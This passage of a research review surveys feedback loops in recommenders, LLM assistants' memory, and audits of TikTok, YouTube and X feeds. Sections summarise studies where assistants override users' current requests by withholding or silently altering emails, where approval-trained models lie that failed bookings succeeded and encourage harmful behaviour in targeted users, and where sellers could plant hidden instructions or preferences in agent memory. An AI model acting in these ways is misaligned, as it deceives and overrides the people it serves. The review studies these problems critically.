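None of these experiments lasted longer than six months, while many people have used social media for more than ten years. Researchers can't work out the long-term effect from an experiment that measures opinions only once, at the end, because one measurement doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing. If every seven weeks on X's algorithm moved opinions by another 0.12 SD, the total after a year would be about 0.9 SD, which is very large, but it would still be 0.12 SD if the effect reached its limit within the first seven weeks.

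Among the four groups on X, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along. This is weak evidence that the effect levels off early, because the long-term users had not been assigned to the algorithm at random and the two groups might have differed anyway.

Small effects can also fade. The experiments with extensions surveyed people during or just after the changes, so they can't show how long the extra warmth towards the other party would last after the normal feed returned. Short interventions can have lasting effects, as the sleep reminders seem to have had. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for studies of new users, whose opinions no feed has influenced yet.

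The participants were unusual too. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Stray and colleagues could change only what people saw on a desktop computer, although most social media use happens on phones. They also counted only people who kept the extension for at least a week. These choices could raise or lower the estimates. Political content may affect keen followers of politics less, because their minds are made up, or more, because they see so much of it.

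The effect of changing everyone's feed is the hardest to measure. In these experiments, participants' friends kept their normal feeds and posted as before, and creators had no reason to adapt. Kalra notes that changing the feed for 1% of users doesn't change creators' incentives, which makes the experiment easier to interpret but excludes one of the main ways a recommender could affect a society. If outrage stopped attracting an audience, politicians and journalists might write less of it, which would change what even people who ignored the recommendations saw.

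Stray and colleagues expect such effects to make their rankers work better at full scale. That is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it. The rankers could also work worse if creators learned to produce posts that the language model rated as constructive but that weren't.

Simulations can cover a whole network, but their results depend on the assumptions their designers choose. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving a chronological feed to different shares of a platform's users. When everyone has it, engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it rises in a third of the runs. In this model, however, people on the chronological feed see only accounts they have already retweeted, so they can't discover and follow new ones. Discovering and following new accounts may explain the lasting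 effects on X.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that regulation may fail without a better causal understanding of how social media affects societies. Researchers could improve that understanding by assigning whole communities to different feeds, so that friends and local creators change together. They would need many communities with few ties between them and, in most cases, the platform's help. The results might still become obsolete, because a platform can later change its algorithm, as Tucker and Allen point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*.

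## Assistants and agents built on language models

A woman asks an AI agent for a waterproof jacket under $150. The agent reads 200 listings on a shopping site and shows her three. She is not exposed to the other 197, which she could have scrolled through on a results page. She buys a black jacket, and the agent saves a note that she prefers black outdoor clothing.

A month later she wants a rucksack. The agent uses the note to search for black rucksacks and shows her three. She buys one, so two purchases now match the note. If all three jackets were also black, neither purchase is evidence of which colours she likes.

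This is a data loop, with the assistant's memory in place of the training log. It is quicker than the loop in a feed because one sentence in memory changes the next search without anyone retraining a model. It is also hard to correct, because inverse propensity weighting requires the agent's probability of showing each jacket, which engineers might have to estimate by running the same request many times. The shop's ranker also learns from the purchase, which creates another data loop, and the assistant's maker creates a third if it trains new models on users' ratings.

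The preference loop still works by changing the woman's own taste. If she comes to like black after wearing it for a year, the note will have become true, and no one will be able to tell from her purchases that it began as a guess.

### What the assistant remembers

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, warn that stale memories can contaminate later rankings and that wrong summaries can distort a user's profile. How fast such errors build up depends partly on the instructions for updating the memory. In a pilot test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), language models updated a profile over eight rounds of messages, with separate fields for observed facts, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The prompt required them to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Deployed memory systems work in a similar way, but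 this rule made the profile almost certain to grow.

An assistant's memory can affect which facts people see as well as which products. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests this with 100 scenarios in 25 domains. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. When the assistant applies a stored preference, its answer can shrink to "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide and no way for the user to know that anything is missing.

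Some of the scenarios involve choices that depend on the user's own values. With neutral memory, two of the models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, these models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers. Assistants also write memories from what they read, so a line in an email or on a web page can be stored as a preference the user never expressed.

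### When the record overrides the request

Someone who changes their mind can tell an assistant directly, which seems better than retraining a feed by clicking on different things. But *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) found that assistants sometimes follow their picture of the user instead of the current instruction. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in" when the user hasn't authorised it.

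Yang collected 118 public reports about assistants and companion chatbots, and many describe something similar. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, called the requests procrastination and refused. Such reports can't show how common the behaviour is, so Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting.

Each model spent ten rounds talking to a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex. In some runs the executive defended the decision or wavered over it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested message in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GLM-5 in 34. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro each did so in 44, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five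 of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation must have caused the resistance.

Of the 197 messages the models did write, 36% contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or softer wording. A second scenario produced larger changes. A simulated founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the email announced a pause or delay instead, and in the other 45 the model held the email back.

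#### What people did with the wrong letter

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant. Participants managed a pretend investment in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. Later they decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter.

When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 53 of 60 people sent it. Another 60 people got a letter that suspended the investment instead, with no notice of the change. Of these, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a cancellation and 8 sent nothing. This second group rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the first group rated theirs.

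Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. The letter may not have changed the minds of all 34, because 43% of the people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% of everyone who was given the altered letter. Yang asked participants what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell how many had noticed the switch.

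When the assistant openly resisted by questioning the decision before drafting anything, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, and every letter was a cancellation. Even asking permission to give an opinion lowered the share who sent a letter from 88% with the obedient assistant to 61%. An assistant that checks every change of mind would therefore stop some people from acting on their decision.

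Users sometimes welcome resistance from an assistant. One programmer in the public reports, who wanted to learn, had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was pleased. This user had set the rule, whereas the models in the Alex scenario had inferred one.

Each experiment took place within a single conversation, so the results don't show what happens when memory carries over between sessions. The simulated executive also gave no reason for changing their mind, which may have made the change look like a mistake.

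### Training on users' approval

Unlike an assistant's memory, which changes how it treats one person, ratings can change the model that everyone uses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a company trains a model to earn a thumbs-up from its users. In each round, the model talks to simulated users, the users approve or disapprove of its replies, and training makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

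In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool and tended to rate the model lower if it mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.

Most people would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in that second setting "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Because so few conversations contained harmful replies, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

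Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

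These results are relevant to the argument that a long horizon gives a system an incentive to change its users, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. A model can exploit approval that comes right after its reply without planning far ahead. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but training became unstable, so this is weak evidence about the effect of long horizons.

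The main weakness is that a small language model simulated the users. A case with real users followed within months. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the memory feature strengthened the effect.

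The episode is good evidence that approval data can push a widely used assistant towards pleasing people, but it is not evidence of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

### Language models inside a recommender

A language model can also shape a feed without the user ever talking to it. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, reviewed 116 recent studies and found five roles that a language model can play in a recommender:

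- It can invent extra training data, for instance by guessing which of two items with no sales a user would prefer.
- It can write profiles of users and items.
- It can choose or reorder the recommendations.
- It can explain them.
- It can run the whole process as an agent.

The researchers tested one published system for each of the first three roles, using records of film ratings, Amazon book purchases and visits to businesses on Yelp. They split each record at one date, trained the system on the earlier part and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually consumed. The researchers then added some of the recommendations to the record as if the user had consumed them, and retrained the system.

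A mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of a user's record that comes from recommendations instead of actual viewing. Suppose a man watched ten films in one period. With α = 1, his record gets ten recommended films and none of the ones he watched. With α = 0.5, it gets five of each. The researchers mostly used α = 1, which they describe as a stress test, not a realistic condition. They looked for problems in the material the language model generated, in the recommendations, and in how both changed over the five periods.

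#### Invented people and invented films

The profile-writing system used GPT-4o to infer facts about users from the films they had rated. It got the occupation wrong for 93% of users, the age group for 74% and the gender for 25%. It labelled many people "film critic", which isn't an occupation in the dataset. Always guessing "man" would have been wrong for about 28% of the people in the full film dataset, hardly worse than the model. When the researchers ran the same request twice, the inferred age changed for 21% of users.

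The system that chooses recommendations directly also recommended items that did not exist, including a restaurant called "BistroChili's". These were about 4% of its films, 7% of its books and 13% of its Yelp businesses.

Retraining neither removed these errors nor made most of them much worse. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, and the inferred share of men among the film users rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

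#### Popularity and polarisation

Park and colleagues measured popularity bias by comparing the average popularity of the recommended items with that of the items people chose. The systems that invented data and wrote profiles favoured popular items on all three datasets, and the gap grew over the five periods. The system that recommended directly did not widen the gap at first, possibly because its invented items made the lists look more varied.

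The claim about polarisation is based on how that third system represents each user internally, as a list of numbers. The researchers split the film users into two groups by their numbers in the last period, then looked at the same groups in earlier periods. The distance between the groups' centres had grown from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none.

This is weaker evidence of polarised exposure than it sounds. The two groups had almost identical histories by genre, and the system recommended them similar mixes of popular and obscure films. The model was treating the groups as increasingly different, but these measures don't show that they saw different kinds of film. Choosing the groups at the end also makes a large final gap more likely, though the groups for the conventional recommender were chosen the same way.

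The researchers then checked which item in each user's history the model weighted most heavily. For 86–92% of users, the system had recommended that item earlier. With α = 0.5, the figure fell to 45–65%. The researchers take this as a sign that the system reinforces its own choices. But with α = 0.5, about half of the new items in each history are recommendations, so a model that gave most weight to recent items would produce a similar figure.

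Over the five periods, the system's accuracy at finding films that people really chose fell by up to 6% with α = 1 but rose by 24% with α = 0.5. Keeping real choices in the data seems to matter a great deal, at least for this system, which used OPT-6.7B, a small open model from 2022. The researchers repeated the content-generation phase with two newer models and found similar biases and inventions.

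### Many users, one model

Feeds are personalized, but millions of people may get answers from the same language model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. People tell the model what they think, the model learns from them, and they take its answers as independent confirmation, even though those answers reflect their own opinions.

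Their mathematical model has one language model and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements of it. The language model gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value, and 0.2 means counting it at a fifth. After a full round trip, old confidence comes back multiplied by

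k = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, k is 0.25, so old confidence shrinks on every round trip and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, k is 4, so old confidence quadruples on every round trip without any new evidence. New measurements add up only at a steady rate, too slowly to offset this growth, so the early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that whenever k is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the true value.

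The proof depends on people never realising that the model learned from them, and on the model having no other source of facts. A large group doesn't necessarily pass the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

#### A simulation and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority and gave no one outside evidence, so the result shows that the process can happen in language but gives little indication of how often it would.

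To study real behaviour, they used WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with a free ChatGPT site over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model arrives, since that version has learned from more recent human data.

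Support for the first prediction was mixed, as variety in these ideas fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support, with a downward turn in variety at all three version changes they could examine. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

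Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for different things. The messages also show only what people typed into a chatbot, and someone who asks narrower questions about religion hasn't necessarily changed their beliefs.

### Simulated users who agree with the recommender

Some companies, including Pinterest, train recommenders on simulated users, and some researchers worry that the recommender and the simulated user could reinforce each other's errors. For example, if the recommender keeps offering male pop singers and a language model simulating the user keeps accepting them, both will assign a higher probability to a taste that the real person may not have.

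*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* describes a simulation of this process. A language model with a profile and a memory picks one item from each list, and the choice feeds into later recommendations. In *Personalized Communication Skills for Agentic Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) study simulated users that check recommendations before a person sees them. They argue that a simulated user working only from one person's limited history tends to keep the same narrow view. To address this, they let it consult agents that stand in for other people, which improved recommendations on three datasets.

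The improvement is consistent with the original simulated users having been too narrow, but it doesn't measure whether two systems reinforce each other. The simulation of 100 people and their authority comes closer, because one model played both sides and their views converged. However, it tracked opinions rather than choices of songs or films. Mutual reinforcement is still a hypothesis for recommenders used by real people.

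### Agents that retune a live recommender

At Meta, a language-model agent has taken over some of the work of adjusting recommenders. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a video service that gathers candidate videos from several sources. Every three days, the agent reads statistics on each source's performance, reviews its last three rounds of decisions and their results, and proposes new shares for the sources. A separate program keeps the total within budget. The changes then go live, and an experiment on users measures their effect.

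The agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time. Its second overcorrected and had no clear effect. After several more rounds, viewing sessions were up by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test on millions of people. On another service, the agent cut computing costs by millions of dollars a year without lowering engagement. Running the agent cost tens of dollars per deployment.

These are measured results, and the changes are modest. The agent decides only how many candidates each source may supply and does not choose which videos people see. But it keeps changes that raised engagement and reverses the rest. Like the selection among models in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, this process could favour changes that work by altering what people want. A person currently supervises the agent. Azhar and colleagues expect automatic limits to replace that supervision gradually, but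 they have not tested this.

### Agents on the user's side

The same technology could let users override a platform's choices. A user could tell an agent what kind of feed they want, and the agent could reorder the platform's list or build a new one. A request for fewer famous films is better evidence of what someone wants than a year of clicks. The user has also endorsed the change in advance, as in the example of the student who asked to be made to like mathematics.

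Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, tested an agent that builds new recommendation lists. It starts with the ten related items on a product or film page, opens the page of the one that looks most useful, and adds the recommendations there to its pool. After eight such steps it has seen up to 90 items, and it picks ten that meet the user's request. It needs only the platform data that any visitor can see.

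| Request | Platform's own list | Agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| Five older and five newer films | Met for 0% of users | Met for 68% |
| Many film genres | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| Many music genres | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five cheaper and five dearer household products | Met for 16% of users | Met for 64% |

An earlier agent that only reordered the platform's ten items did no better than the platform, because reordering a list of ten new films cannot add an old one.

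The test used records of 100 users per dataset and an imitation platform. The scores measure whether the lists had the requested mix, not whether anyone enjoyed them. A real platform might block an agent that opened eight extra pages on every visit, though Sato suggests storing recommendations from the user's ordinary browsing instead. The agent can only reach items that the platform links to, so it can't find items that the platform never recommends.

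The best live evidence is a browser extension that Stray and colleagues tested, which showed that outsiders can rerank major feeds for months. Because researchers chose the rankings, the test did not show whether people would choose a more varied feed for themselves and keep it after the first week.

An agent on the user's side removes the platform's incentive to maximise watch time. But it also has a memory, so it can recreate the data loop from the black jacket example by treating its own past choices as evidence of the user's taste.

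### Which choices to hand over

Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose a "delegation spectrum" for deciding how much to leave to an agent. Delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, when the agent can check the result against objective criteria, and when a mistake would be cheap or easy to reverse. Some of their examples are:

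| Choice | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
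| Plan a honeymoon | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and some are debatable. For example, the researchers would delegate more of the decision when choosing health insurance than when choosing a film for the evening, even though a bad policy could ruin a family. They do want a person to share the insurance decision.

The spectrum also treats each choice separately, but feedback loops come from repeated choices. Printer paper is the safest item on the list for any single order. But if an agent reorders the same brand for ten years, it never shows its owner a better one, and the owner's purchase record will look like complete loyalty to that brand.

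### Sellers who write for the agent

If agents choose for people, sellers will compete to influence the agents. Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify expect this to change advertising. A sponsored place at the top of a page is worth little if no person sees it, so payment may shift towards things an agent reads, such as structured product data or service guarantees. They also expect some sellers to inflate that data, publish machine-written material designed to sway language models, or hide instructions to the agent in a web page.

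These are forecasts, and the paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens or how well it works. The nearest measurement comes from *Remembered as Brief*, where a planted preference led two models to make choices for the user without explaining the trade-off. That benchmark didn't test shopping, but a seller could try to plant a preference the same way. If a line in a jacket listing entered the agent's memory as the woman's own preference, it could affect what she saw long after she had forgotten the jacket.

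Paid placement would also be harder for her to recognise. On a results page, she can compare a sponsored jacket with the ones below it, but an assistant shows her only three jackets and a reason for each. Unless the assistant tells her that a seller paid for one of them, she would have to read the other 197 listings to suspect it.

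## How to audit a system that adapts to its users

An auditor who read all 200 jacket listings would know which ones the shopping agent had left out, but not whether it would have left out the same ones for another customer. To find out, the auditor would have to rerun the agent and change only the customer. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) quotes a definition of an algorithm audit in which researchers give a system a planned series of inputs and infer its hidden workings from the outputs. This is harder with a system that adapts to its users, because each output affects the next input.

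### Why a full feed proves little

Suppose a teenager's feed is full of sad videos. The app may have pushed them, but she may also have searched for them, or it may have been a bad week in the news. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what she would have seen if the app, her searches or the news had been different.

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask auditors to name an intervention, an outcome and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. For the teenager, the intervention could be lingering on sad videos, the outcome could be her next 200 videos, and the metric could be the percentage that are sad. An auditor could also intervene on the recommendations or on what other users do.

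One metric is reachability, which measures how far users can raise their chance of getting a particular item by changing their own ratings. Sharma and colleagues extend earlier versions from a single turn to several. If the woman with the stunt videos could rate her next ten videos any way she liked and still have only a 1% chance of getting the bicycle-repair lesson, she would have little control over her feed. In their tests, matrix factorisation gave users better reachability than a neural network that reads ratings in sequence, but it also let other people's ratings change a user's recommendations more.

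### Replacing the rabbit hole with three links

Researchers have defined "filter bubble" as a fall in the diversity of someone's recommendations and also as a group's habit of talking mostly among themselves. Two studies of the same platform can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, propose dropping such terms and measuring what users engage with, what they see and what they think. Researchers could then test three causal links:

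1. What users engage with changes what the system shows them.
2. What they see changes what they think, including their preferences and emotions.
3. What they think changes what they engage with.

A data loop needs only the first link, while a preference loop needs all three. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani believe each link probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and depend on the setting. The studies of these links measure different things, so we can't combine their results to show a complete loop.

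They also argue that a narrow feed matters only if it changes what someone thinks. That seems too strict, because a musician who loses listeners because of a feedback loop in the data is worse off even if nobody's taste changes.

The main audit methods differ in which links they can test:

| Method | Engagement changes exposure | Exposure changes thought | Thought changes engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
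| Scripted accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual bots | Yes | No | No |
| Donated records | Correlation only | Correlation only, with surveys | Correlation only, with surveys |
| Browser extensions | Possible | Yes, with surveys | Partly |
| Platform tests | Yes | Yes, with surveys | Partly |
| Simulation | Depends on the model | Assumed | Assumed |

### An audit with invented numbers

A scripted account, often called a sock puppet, is an automated test account that follows fixed rules. Suppose an auditor opens 40 of them on a video app, all with the same age, location and viewing history. At the start, 5% of the videos in their feeds are sad.

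The auditor picks 20 of 40 accounts at random to play every sad video to the end and skip all other videos after two seconds. The other 20 are controls, which play the same number of videos to the end, chosen without regard to content. All 40 accounts run at the same time. After 500 videos, sad videos make up 30% of the first group's feeds and 8% of the controls' feeds.

effect of lingering = (30 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 22 percentage points

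Without the controls, the auditor would have reported 25 points. The 3-point rise among the controls must have some other cause, such as more sad videos being available that week.

To check whether chance could explain the 22-point difference, the auditor should treat each account as one observation, because the videos within a feed depend on one another. If the final percentages have a standard deviation of 6 points among the lingering accounts and 3 among the controls, the standard error of the difference is √(36/20 + 9/20) = 1.5 points, which is far smaller than the observed difference.

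Next comes recovery. The lingering accounts stop and start behaving like the controls, whose feeds stay at 8%:

| Videos since the lingering stopped | Sad videos in the feed | Gap from controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 22 points |
| 50 | 19% | 11 points |
| 100 | 13% | 5 points |
| 150 | 10% | 2 points |

If a gap below 3 points counts as recovery, recovery takes between 100 and 150 videos. The auditor needs to set this threshold in advance. If the auditor instead waits until the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, recovery will appear faster with fewer accounts, because small gaps aren't statistically significant in small samples.

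The accounts in this audit linger according to a rule, so the audit can show how the app responds to lingering but not how a real teenager would react to the feed. She might get bored, close the app or talk to a friend, or she might grow sadder and linger more. The accounts have no preferences, so the audit cannot detect a preference shift. It also cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers see feeds like these, because that depends on how many linger as consistently as the accounts do.

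### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on TikTok's mobile app. Their accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking reached 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5%, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

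The researchers then had to create accounts with identical histories, so they recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about each video watched and resent it from new accounts. They checked these clones with a request that returns upcoming videos without registering a view, so the measurement didn't affect the feed. The clones received about as much cooking content as the original.

In a test with six clones of a cooking account, two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feeds of the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that marked "Not Interested", which was close to the baseline. Skipping therefore reduced cooking content by 14.5 points compared with continuing to watch. Without the clones that kept watching, an auditor comparing with the original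 account's 44.5% would have overestimated the reduction at 28.5 points. Even the clones that kept watching saw less cooking than the original, possibly because they did not inherit its 25 searched videos.

Finally, Kaplan and colleagues tested for "relapse" by having some accounts that had rejected a topic start watching it again, while matched accounts kept rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, those that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than their matches in all five runs for cooking, four for fitness and two for betting. Among accounts that had used "Not Interested", this happened in two runs for cooking, two for fitness and one for betting.

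"Relapse" is a loaded word for this result, because the accounts were watching the topic again and a system that adapts to its users should respond to that. The response is still a problem for someone trying to stop gambling, who may watch one betting video in a weak moment. Each relapse test also compared only two accounts and treated their videos as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

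### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Scripted accounts usually follow habits that a researcher made up. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used real people's habits instead. They wanted to know whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would choose for themselves.

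Neither of the usual methods could measure the recommender's effect on what people watch. Records of what people watch don't include the recommendations they ignored. Bots that click on recommendations may end up with partisan videos, but so might a person who ignored every recommendation, and the recommender is responsible only for the difference between what the bot and that person watch.

The researchers extracted sequences of 120 YouTube videos from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. For the main experiment, they selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist content and 93 from people who watched far-right content. They deliberately oversampled far-right histories because these made up only about 1% of the full sample.

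For each history, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the person's first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos they split up:

- The control bot went on watching what the real person had watched.
- One bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos.
- One picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

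The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and subtracted the score of the bot that followed recommendations from that of the control:

preference gap = score of the person's own videos − score of the recommended videos

A positive gap means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The estimated gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale where zero is neutral. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. It did not change as the bots followed more recommendations, so there was no sign that each recommendation led to something more extreme. A separate experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

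People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them later. Here, a recent burst of far-right viewing mostly came with a larger gap, which suggests that the later viewing reflected the person's own interest more than an overreaction by YouTube.

#### How quickly YouTube forgot

In a second experiment, a bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history for 90 more. A control bot watched videos only from the far-right viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the first bot's sidebar looked like a centrist viewer's and its homepage was neutral on average, but the homepage still contained a few far-right videos at the end of the experiment.

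The researchers repeated this with bots that had watched 120 far-right videos before switching. The longer history did not change how quickly the sidebar recovered, but the homepage recovered more slowly. Recovery time therefore depends on which part of a product the auditor measures.

#### What the comparison leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that personal preferences matter most and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. Their study is good evidence against the claim that simply following YouTube's recommendations in 2023 led viewers to extreme content. It is not evidence about the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

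The evidence is weaker on where the preferences came from. The control bot replayed what a person had watched on YouTube, including videos YouTube had recommended. If those recommendations had given the person a taste for far-right videos in 2020, the experiment would treat that taste as the person's own preference. The bots also could not develop tastes, so a preference loop could exist without showing up in the results.

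A person can also pick the one extreme video from a moderate list, while the bots picked the top video or a random one. The bots watched much faster than a person would, fitting several months of activity into two or three days. The researchers doubt that the speed mattered but can't rule it out.

### Accounts run by language models

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, based on census data and a survey of political types. The language model GPT-4o used the persona to decide whether the account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

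Every account used both the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The researchers compared the two with an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

If 12% of posts in the For You feed are toxic, compared with 8% in the Following feed, the amplification is 50%. This measure can make small differences in rare content look large, since a rise from 0.5% to 1% counts as 100% amplification.

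X's For You feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Accounts with right-leaning personas saw less left-leaning content in For You than in their chronological feeds. But X also had some influence on the chronological feeds, because the accounts had chosen whom to follow from a page of its suggestions.

The design also separates the effect of who users are from the effect of what they do. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but differed in one detail visible to X, such as the age on the profile. On average, changing the age, gender or location had almost no effect. Statistically significant effects for individual personas were about twice as common as chance would produce, so some are probably real, but perhaps half are false positives.

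*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) followed 68 accounts for up to 16 days. It measured separately whether the feed moved towards an account's interests, towards polarising topics, and towards one side of an argument. In one group, accounts began with an interest in a polarising topic but also watched and liked any cooking videos they encountered. US politics soon made up 60–80% of the feed for the accounts interested in it. For accounts interested in vaccines or climate change, cooking videos almost entirely replaced videos on those topics.

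This suggests that TikTok treats the topics differently, but not necessarily that it suppresses misinformation. The accounts rewarded cooking videos every time, and TikTok may just have more new cooking videos to show. Pecher and colleagues reply that hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. But how often people have used a hashtag is at best a rough guide to how many new videos are available.

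### Findings that expire

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits, which took about nine person-months. Published code was missing or incomplete, and TikTok's pages had changed. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar, measured by shared hashtags, compared with 35% in an earlier audit. An auditor who compares just two accounts could easily mistake this randomness for personalisation.

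The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used the website instead of the app. TikTok may have given follows less weight, or it may never have registered them. Auditors need to confirm that the platform recorded their accounts' actions before they interpret the absence of an effect.

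Results also depended on the metric, and TikTok banned 20 of the accounts during or after the study. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that a system might detect test accounts and treat them differently.

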